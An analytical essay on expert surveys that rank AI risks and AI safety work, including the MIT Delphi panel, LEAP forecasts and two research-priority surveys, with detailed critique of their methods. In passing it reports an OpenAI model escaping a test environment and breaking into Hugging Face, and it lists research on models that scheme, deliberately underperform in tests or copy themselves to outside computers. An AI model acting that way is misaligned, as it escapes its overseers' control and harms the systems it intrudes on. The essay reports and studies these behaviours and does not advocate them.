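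A figure of 21.5% is the average number of points experts gave to a catastrophe, although MIT's *Severity Rankings* describes its bars as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic". The average would be the same if every expert gave a catastrophe 21.5 points, or if about a fifth gave it 100 and the others gave it none. The paper reports that experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes, so the spread of their answers matters as well as the average.

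The 18 estimates also cannot be combined into one overall probability. MIT Sloan warns against doing so because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each risk had a 10% chance of catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the risks were different names for the same few disasters, the chance could be little higher than the largest single estimate. A news release from the University of Queensland (2026) reported at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI". That is correct as a lower bound, but the panel never estimated the probability for AI as a whole.

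Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) went further and reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". The survey can't support a probability of mass death, because experts could choose the top severity level for financial losses or lost freedoms alone. The article also mistook the five risks with the highest mean severity for the five most likely to end in catastrophe. False information is on that list with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but at least two risks outside it have a higher chance: AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with people's, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%.

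### A different order for each question

Five risks stay above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). With mitigation, environmental harm and inequality replace competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. Panellists gave structural reasons for the risks that remained. One argued that power centralisation persists because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits.

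The researchers also asked every expert which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer share a common picture of the facts. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so experts picked even the top risk only about twice as often as expected by chance.

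Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may respond to whatever is prominent outside their own fields, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The written comments support the second explanation. One panellist chose overreliance because it gradually erodes people's judgment and is hard to reverse, and the scale has no column for weakened judgment.

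The comments also show that experts used different criteria to choose a "top concern", so the votes mix different judgments. One expert picked the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years, when most of the chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come. Another left out risks that governments and companies would probably reduce soon, and chose those that are harder to prevent. The first expert's reasoning helps identify good uses of money, but the second's may lead to poor ones, because spending may do little to reduce a risk that is hard to prevent.

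How the taxonomy splits the risks also affects this vote. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are separate entries, though both concern what people can believe. A combined entry would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than about three-quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

### Who is exposed and who should act

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, from AI developers to members of the public, are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Users of AI and other people affected by its decisions typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but the affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. The panel judged information, national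 security and finance the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem here. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the full cost in lost business, while everyone shares the benefits. They note that in aviation and medicine, too, the people exposed to the risks are not the people in charge, but those fields use regulation, liability and enforcement to address this. Such rules are weak or missing for AI.

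Some panellists disagreed about what responsibility meant. One compared AI companies to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if they were answerable for stabbings. Another thought that blaming regulators for AI risks was like blaming judges for crimes. The question left room for such disputes because a single score covered who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A regulator with a duty to act and a company that causes the problem could both score 5.

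This part of the survey comes closest to identifying who is responsible for the risks, but it lists types of organisation rather than particular companies or ministries. It also doesn't settle who should pay. A foundation might fund work that developers ought to do themselves, because they aren't doing it.

### What counted as a catastrophe

In an early version of the scale, a catastrophic financial loss started at $10 billion. Six people who tested it found this too low, since some risks already cause that much damage in a year. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore fits no level, and one panellist asked where to put it. The researchers say a sixth level would have taken experts more effort without a matching gain in precision.

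Other panellists had trouble with the threshold itself. In comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, they spread the $100 billion over five years and wrote that current losses already exceeded $20 billion a year. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls the threshold "deliberately high" and says it pushes experts to think beyond familiar problems. These readings are incompatible. If ordinary cybercrime adds up to a catastrophe, the chance of one by 2030 should be close to 100%, and the panel's 21% is far too low. The 21% is much more alarming if a catastrophe has to be a single extraordinary event. The panel's average probably combines estimates based on both readings.

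The scale also counts losses without subtracting gains. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the total loss would be $100 billion. That would meet the definition of a catastrophe even if AI made most people better off.

It is also unclear what experts compared the harm with. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, where Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of AI alone. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may simply have become associated with risks that already existed. During the survey, a panellist had asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The objection is a good one and matters for spending. If the chance of a $100 billion loss from cyberattacks is 21%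 with AI and would be 15% without it, work on AI can remove only the extra six percentage points.

Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. The scale puts a million deaths at the same level as a $100 billion loss, which implicitly values a death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They think fixing this properly would take a separate Delphi study on the scale alone. The ranking may favour harms that are easy to picture at the top level, such as a cyberattack, over gradual social changes.

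The top level has no upper limit, so a $100 billion loss and the extinction of humanity both score 5. Two risks that each have a 20% chance of catastrophe therefore look equally bad, even if one would do thousands of times as much harm as the other.

### Using the scores to divide money

The most worth spending on a risk is its expected loss, but the panel's estimates put that limit so high that it rules out almost no spending. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. If the smallest catastrophe costs $100 billion, each risk has an expected loss of at least $5 billion over five years, about five times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on all of AI safety in 2026.

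The chance of catastrophe also varies too little across the risks to decide much on its own. The highest figure is 21.5% and the lowest is above 5%, so the largest possible ratio is about four to one. Hazards A and B differ in tractability by fifty to one. If real AI risks differ even half as much, tractability will matter more than the panel's probabilities. The sizes of the catastrophes might differ enough to outweigh tractability, but the top level doesn't show those differences.

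The survey's closest proxy for tractability is the fall in the chance of catastrophe between the two scenarios. Pragmatic mitigations cut it by about 58% for competitive dynamics, 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for power centralisation. On this evidence, competitive dynamics looks like the most tractable of the four. Saeri and colleagues, who measured the falls in percentage points, are more cautious, noting that larger risks have more room to fall and that some mitigations may already be under way. Comparing proportions, as here, removes much of the first problem but not the second.

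Costs could still reverse the order. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the reduction in risk would be worth $9.6 billion for competitive dynamics and $9 billion for weapons and cyberattacks. If the first reduction cost $8 billion and the second $1 billion, they would return $1.20 and $9 per dollar spent. The scenario also applies mitigations to every risk at once, so measures aimed at one risk may account for part of the fall in another.

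It isn't clear which mitigations the experts had in mind. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would fix experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. In their pilot tests, people took the phrase to mean realistic measures in the near term. The panel's comments range more widely:

- On dangerous capabilities, one expert assumed controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release.
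- On misalignment, another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress.
- On cyberattacks, a third imagined attackers and defenders all having the same AI tools.
- On power centralisation, a fourth assumed that the measures would target safety and leave competition between companies alone.

The averages therefore combine guesses about different policies, and none of them is a single package that a funder could pay for. One panellist noticed that the estimates for overreliance differed by about five points between the two scenarios, and wondered whether experts were just subtracting a round number.

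Another difficulty is that each risk has a different panel, because experts rated only their own fields. Environmental harm and weapons are both at 12% after mitigation, but if environmental specialists are more alarmed about their subject than weapons specialists are about theirs, the tie means little. Saeri and colleagues reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept that specialists may be more worried about their own subjects, and that skilled forecasters often give lower probabilities for extreme events.

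Some of the 24 risks cause others. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Panellists scored such causes in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its effects already appeared under other risks. The first method counts the same disaster several times, and the second makes a root cause look unimportant. Neither score measures how much weakening the cause would reduce total harm, which is what a funder needs to know.

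The panel's ratings are most useful as a list of subjects for closer study. Burnham quotes Slattery as saying that the team isn't predicting that these harms will happen, only reporting what experts think deserves attention now. The leading risks are rated so closely that their order could change quickly. The experts finished their ratings months before July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios mentioned the incident alongside the results.

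Saeri and colleagues propose a further Delphi study on which mitigations work and how tractable the risks are, which would supply some of the information needed to set a budget. In the next phase that MIT Sloan announced, the team will instead read public documents from AI developers and other large companies to judge whether their responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. A company that put most of its money into a cheap and effective measure against a moderate risk could do badly on that test, even if it had prevented more harm than its rivals.

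## Checking the panel against forecasters and models

The Delphi panel's figures would be easier to trust if other experts had reached similar ones using a different method. The closest comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has been surveyed since June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as people whom policymakers might consult, such as leading AI scientists, economists and staff at frontier AI companies. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run for US intelligence agencies.

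*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

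The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Speed may not be the only cause, because rapid progress might also come with a fiercer race between states.

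The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if progress is slow. These shares could help a funder choose between AI and other dangers, such as pandemics, but not rank the AI hazards against each other.

### Why the two panels disagree

Multiplying the LEAP experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance gives about a 15% chance of a major harm event by 2031. This estimate is rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. One category of AI risk should not be more likely to cause a disaster than all categories together, so either the panels disagree or they answered different questions.

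| | Delphi panel | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial loss | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms | Eight more kinds | None |
| Measures against AI risks | No new ones | Whatever the forecaster expects |
| Average reported | Mean | Median |
| Estimate | 21.5% for one risk | About 15% for all AI risks |

The threshold for deaths makes the gap more puzzling, since LEAP's is 20,000 times lower. The other differences all help to explain it.

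Only the Delphi scale includes intangible harms, such as the global collapse of democracy. These could explain much of the 18% that the panel gave to power centralisation. They explain less of the 21% it gave to weapons and cyberattacks, where the worst outcomes are mostly deaths and financial losses. LEAP's experts also take political harm seriously, but over a longer period. If AI progress is rapid, they see a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

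LEAP asked about an "event", while some Delphi panellists added up ordinary losses over five years. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how much this difference matters. Interpolating between the experts' median forecasts of losses reported to the FBI gives a total for 2026 to 2030 of about $170 billion if AI progress is slow and $240 billion if it is rapid. Both totals are well above $100 billion, and rapid progress adds only about $70 billion.

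The 21.5% also applies only if nobody takes new measures against AI risks, whereas LEAP's forecasters could allow for any measures they expected. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure falls to 12%, below LEAP's 15%. Part of the remaining difference may come from using means instead of medians, since a few very high answers can pull up a mean.

The choice of experts can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people the institute brought together because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both panels studied here are much broader, but the Delphi panel's volunteers may have included more people who were worried about AI.

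The form of the question could also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with no firm view who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels of harm would have given 20 to catastrophe. An expert who considered one risk at a time would also never have had to check whether the 24 answers made sense together.

Together, these differences could account for the whole gap, so the gap doesn't prove that either panel is badly calibrated. But they also cast doubt on the Delphi ranking, because they inflate some estimates by a larger proportion than others, which could change the order. Adding up ordinary losses mainly raises the estimates for fraud and cyberattacks, while counting intangible harms mainly raises the estimate for power centralisation.

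LEAP offers only a little direct evidence about how the hazards rank. When asked what would cause the major harm event, its forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Cyberattacks are also near the top of the Delphi ranking, but its top five has no separate category for ordinary malfunctions. The panels don't necessarily disagree, because the ranking can change with the size of disaster that a funder wants to prevent. A failed power grid could easily kill 50 people but is much less likely to kill a million.

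### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Calibration can be measured only on questions whose answers are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

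More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the score reached 94% by September 2026. The same experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach 80% reliability by the end of the year on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached three hours and six minutes before that survey closed.

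Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median predictions for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to 75%.

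If forecasters underestimate AI's abilities, they probably underestimate its dangers too, but LEAP's two scenarios limit how large this error can be. The experts put the chance of the largest catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, so even someone certain of rapid progress would raise the estimate only to 5%. A larger correction would require the experts to be wrong about how dangerous capable AI is, which we can't determine from benchmark scores.

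Good forecasting records also don't show whom to believe about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Weighting participants by their records, as Cooke's model does, would therefore probably have changed the group's risk estimates very little. The evidence for superforecasters' skill also comes from much shorter periods. A 2015 study, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found them as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. That is a much stronger reason to listen to them about next year's cybercrime than to let them decide whether misalignment outranks power centralisation.

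### Breaking a hazard into steps

Experts may find it easier to estimate a hazard in parts. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants and spacecraft through probabilistic risk assessment, which traces each chain of events from the first failure to the final harm and estimates the probability of each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps such chains for six AI risks, including cyberattacks and gradual loss of control.

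Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack 50 organisations a year, that 10% of the attacks succeed, that 30% of those victims pay, and that the average payment is $550,000. The yearly loss is

100 × 50 × 0.10 × 0.30 × $550,000 = $82.5 million.

If AI lets each group attack 80 organisations and raises the success rate to 15%, the loss rises to $198 million, $115.5 million of it due to AI. The Delphi survey could not separate AI's contribution in this way. A funder can also use the model to estimate what a mitigation would be worth. A defence that brought the success rate back down to 10% would save $66 million a year.

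But errors multiply too. If experts set each of the five numbers 50% too high, the result will be more than seven times too high. The model also leaves out any route to harm that its builders didn't think of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a particular problem for AI, because a capable system may find ways to fail that no diagram contains. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of as precise probabilities. Bands that wide can separate two hazards that differ a hundredfold, but would probably leave the Delphi panel's five leading risks tied. The method suits ransomware, which has a record of past attacks, much better than gradual loss of control, where experts would have to guess at almost every link.

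### Language models as panellists

A detailed risk model needs many estimates. The US nuclear regulator's study of five power plants involved several hundred experts and took several years. In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz proposed Scalable Delphi, which replaces the experts with language models. A typical panel has five copies of one model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer. Another copy acts as mediator through the usual Delphi rounds. Each panellist gives an estimate and a plausible range.

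Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on three benchmarks of hacking skill with published results. They hid one AI agent's success rate and had a panel estimate it in a single round from the other results. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were off by about five percentage points on average. Averaging the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the panels were using the evidence. But estimating a missing result from similar ones is far easier than estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

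They also compared the models' estimates with those of two human panels, which had estimated how likely someone would be to develop working malware with the help of AI at five levels of ability. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from one panel's by only 5.0. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than that panel but put the levels in the same order. This is some evidence that an order can be more reliable than the probabilities it is based on, but the levels ran from easy to hard, so the order was fairly obvious.

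Model panels are fast, which helps researchers find faults in their questions. In a repeat of a ransomware study, the models gave oddly low figures for the average ransom. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was about payments alone. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got estimates close to the human experts'. Saeri and colleagues would have needed another round with their panel to reword and retest their disputed $100 billion threshold.

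Agreement within a model panel is weak evidence. In the ransomware study, feedback from the mediator cut the average difference between personas from 2.4 points to 0.5, but different models given the same persona still differed by 4.4 points. In the benchmark tests, the panellists' ranges contained the true answer only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between models.

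AI forecasters have improved since those tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best were about level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024. A live contest avoids that problem. In one, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to be significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Risk models, however, need conditional estimates, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a certain AI tool. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test, and experts still thought it was behind the top superforecasters.

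The most promising use of a model panel for ranking is to repeat the exercise under different rules. Researchers could merge some of the 24 risks, reword the financial threshold or move the deadline, and see which risks stay near the top. The case for ranking a risk highly would be stronger if it stayed there in every version than if it led only under the original wording. Using several different models would also help, but they could all repeat a mistake learned from the same human writing in every version.

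## Two surveys that ranked AI safety and security work instead of hazards

The Delphi panel and the forecasters estimated how much harm AI could do. Two other groups rated work to prevent that harm. One rated areas of technical research, and the other rated projects to secure AI systems and limit AI-assisted attacks. Their ratings come closer to measuring marginal value, which a funder needs to know, but in both cases first place depends on a single person's rating.

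### What $10 million would buy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the earlier survey in May 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, leaving out policy and governance. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 replied. Respondents chose the fields they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

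The statement on importance was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average answers to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five areas, with the number of raters in brackets:

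| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
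| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The tractability question improves on a ranking of hazards because it concerns additional money, so a careful answer already allows for what other funders are doing. But progress on a research problem may not reduce harm. A team could measurably improve a test of hacking ability without anyone acting on the results. One respondent also worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top area, would help developers build more capable models, which would cancel some of the research's benefit. Neither statement covers such side effects.

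The importance question is about solving the whole problem, and $10 million may be far too little to do that. An area can score highly on both questions because a complete solution would be valuable and a small first step is easy.

Eight areas had an average importance of at least 4 but a tractability at least one point lower. Six of them concern security:

- controlling access to models
- securing the supply chain of hardware and software
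- protecting the keys and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data and models while they are in use
- stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers
- detecting models or training data that someone has tampered with

The other two are understanding how language models reason and finding ways to get a model to reveal what it knows.

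O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and they suggest that governments pay for them. That is plausible, since a programme that is too small may achieve nothing. But the survey asked experts only about funding of $10 million. A funder can't tell from the ratings whether an area that looks hopeless at that amount would be worth funding at $100 million or would be hopeless at any amount. For smaller budgets, O'Brien and colleagues recommend tests of dangerous capabilities and similar work. They call this work undercapitalised, but they did not ask respondents to rate current funding. Their direct evidence from the survey is that five respondents named a lack of money for top talent as the main obstacle.

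### A first place that rests on three raters

Three people rated the top area's importance, and all of them gave it the maximum score of 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area's promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.8, and it would have ranked third. An answer of 3 would have lowered the score to 18.4 and the rank to sixth.

Research on detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, such as when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, came sixth with a score of 18.59. This result is sturdier because sixteen people rated the area, so one rater's switch from 5 to 3 on importance would have lowered the score by only about 0.5. Its raters also disagreed less than those of any other area. Even so, a standard 95% interval, treating the two sets of ratings as independent, runs from about 17 to 20.2, which covers every place from third to fifteenth.

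O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one or both questions. These included everything on fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. They also included research on preventing AI from concentrating power, a risk in the Delphi panel's top five. A reader could easily mistake that area's absence for a low score.

Krisper's objection to arithmetic with ranks also applies to multiplying the averages, because the answers measure how strongly experts agreed, not how much good the work would do. An expert who is certain of a modest benefit and one who is certain of an enormous benefit may both answer 5. An expert who answers 2 doubts that the work would significantly reduce the risk, but that answer still adds to the area's score. The lowest-ranked area, a branch of deep learning theory, averaged 2.00 for importance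 and 2.33 for tractability, for a score of 4.67. The top area therefore looks less than five times as promising as an area whose own raters thought it would do little for safety.

Averaging before multiplying can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each expert's ratings multiply to a promise score of 5, but the averages are 3 and 3, so the area scores 9. Something like this could have happened with research on AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. Its 12 raters gave it respectable averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but they disagreed more than the raters of any other area.

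Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while several of the lowest-ranked areas are in deep learning theory. No single respondent could reverse this broad pattern, so it is more reliable than the exact order of the areas.

### Importance divided by effort

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, worked with RAND and several other organisations on *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026. The researchers sent 30 interview invitations, conducted five interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society proposed more, and the organisers merged duplicates. The participants then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched public sources and counted the serious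 efforts already under way.

The team combined the three measures in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

A project with an importance of 36, an effort of 3 and two existing efforts would score 36 ÷ (3 × 3), or 4. With five existing efforts, it would score 2. The formula adds 1 to the number of existing efforts to count the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit. The score uses average rather than marginal value, so it overstates what a new project adds wherever returns are falling.

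The published top tens have little in common:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter attacks on AI | Hub for security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports | Specifications for red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
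| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its host |
| 6 | Public–private partnerships | Sharing information and incident reports |
| 7 | Auditing protocols | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Background checks for key staff |

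Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* says the lists differ because the most cost-effective projects give the field basic tools it lacks, while the most important ones tend to need government action or deep technical research.

Such a split is very likely because of how the formula works. Average importance varies by a factor of about five among the 20 leading projects, but the denominator, effort multiplied by crowding, varies far more. Judging from their published scores, it is less than 4 for the resource hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The cost-effectiveness list therefore consists mostly of easy projects that few others have attempted.

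That can be the right way to spend the first dollar. It helps less with the next $100 million, because the field needs only one resource hub and one set of standard terms, and a funder who pays for everything on the list may still have most of the budget left. The ranking also depends heavily on seven people's estimates of effort.

Two entries appear on both published lists, partly because of editing. The team merged three projects about sharing information, two from the top ten for importance and one from the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Risk management for AI agents had ranked eleventh for importance and entered the top ten when the merger freed a place. Only auditing protocols were in both original top tens. They ranked second for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74, but the published list for that measure omits them, so a funder who reads only that list will miss the project with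 the strongest case across both measures.

To address the lack of defined distances between ordinal ratings, the team converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, to match the descriptions that participants had seen. This separates outstanding projects from merely good ones, but it also makes the average depend almost entirely on how many people answered 5.

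The resource hub shows the effect. Only one set of answers from a group of this size fits its published average and standard deviation: one person rated it 5, one 4, five people 3, four people 2 and one person 1. The converted ratings add up to 105, and the single rating of 5 contributed 100. Had that person answered 4, the hub's average importance would have dropped from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to 0.33, moving it from first place to outside the top ten.

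By the same calculation, nine raters scored the deterrence strategy, and four of them answered 5. If one of those four had answered 4, the strategy would have fallen from first to seventh among the original projects. The conversion is a reasonable answer to Krisper's objection, but it needs many more than a dozen raters to produce a stable ranking.

The two groups surveyed agreed on one point, that confidential computing and the protection of model weights are highly important but hard to achieve. Because the surveys used different questions and scales, this agreement is better evidence than either group's exact ranking.

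### Raters with something to gain

*AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. According to the paper's disclosure statement, four of the recommendations, on red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, public–private partnerships and security standards, match these services and could expand the market for them. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from three more recommendations, on risk management, permissions and mathematical proof. At least seven of the 18 priority areas could therefore bring business to an author's company.

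Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. To manage the conflict of interest, RAND appointed reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected and gave them the full disclosure. It asked them whether any feature of the method could favour the conflicted authors, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is a serious safeguard, and the authors did not supply the importance ratings themselves. The published cost-effectiveness list also omits auditing, one of Irregular's own services, so the result does not look like a simple sales pitch. But reviewers who see a finished study cannot easily tell what a different team would have put on the original list of 60 projects. The disclosures also cover only the authors. Half of the 14 workshop participants came from industry, and some of them may have had similar interests.

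Academic raters can have a stake as well. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of each area, and told them on the survey's opening page that the results were meant to guide funders. Respondents could therefore expect that high ratings might bring money to their own field. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. They take this as a strong sign that good opportunities exist, but people who favour their own work would produce the same result.

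The bias can't have been overwhelming, because some specialists were unenthusiastic. The ten people who rated the use of AI feedback to train other AI systems gave it averages of only 3.10 for importance and 2.80 for tractability. The bias would distort the ranking if it differed between fields, with some groups promoting their work and others judging theirs coolly. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this. They suggest asking future respondents to state their field. An organiser could then compare insiders' ratings with those of researchers in neighbouring fields, who know enough to judge the work but have less to gain from it.

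### How often experts agree on a proposal

Even disinterested experts may not agree on which work is better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured expert agreement in *TASTE*, while building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals, starting from human ones. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

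Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers in different pairs favoured the same proposal. Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, it fell to 49% across all judgments but rose from 59% to 68% among those made with strong confidence.

The Carnegie Mellon experiments found that discussion makes the rankings of people who talked to each other much more similar. The TASTE figures compare people who had not talked to each other, and suggest that a group can agree on a conclusion that another group would not share.

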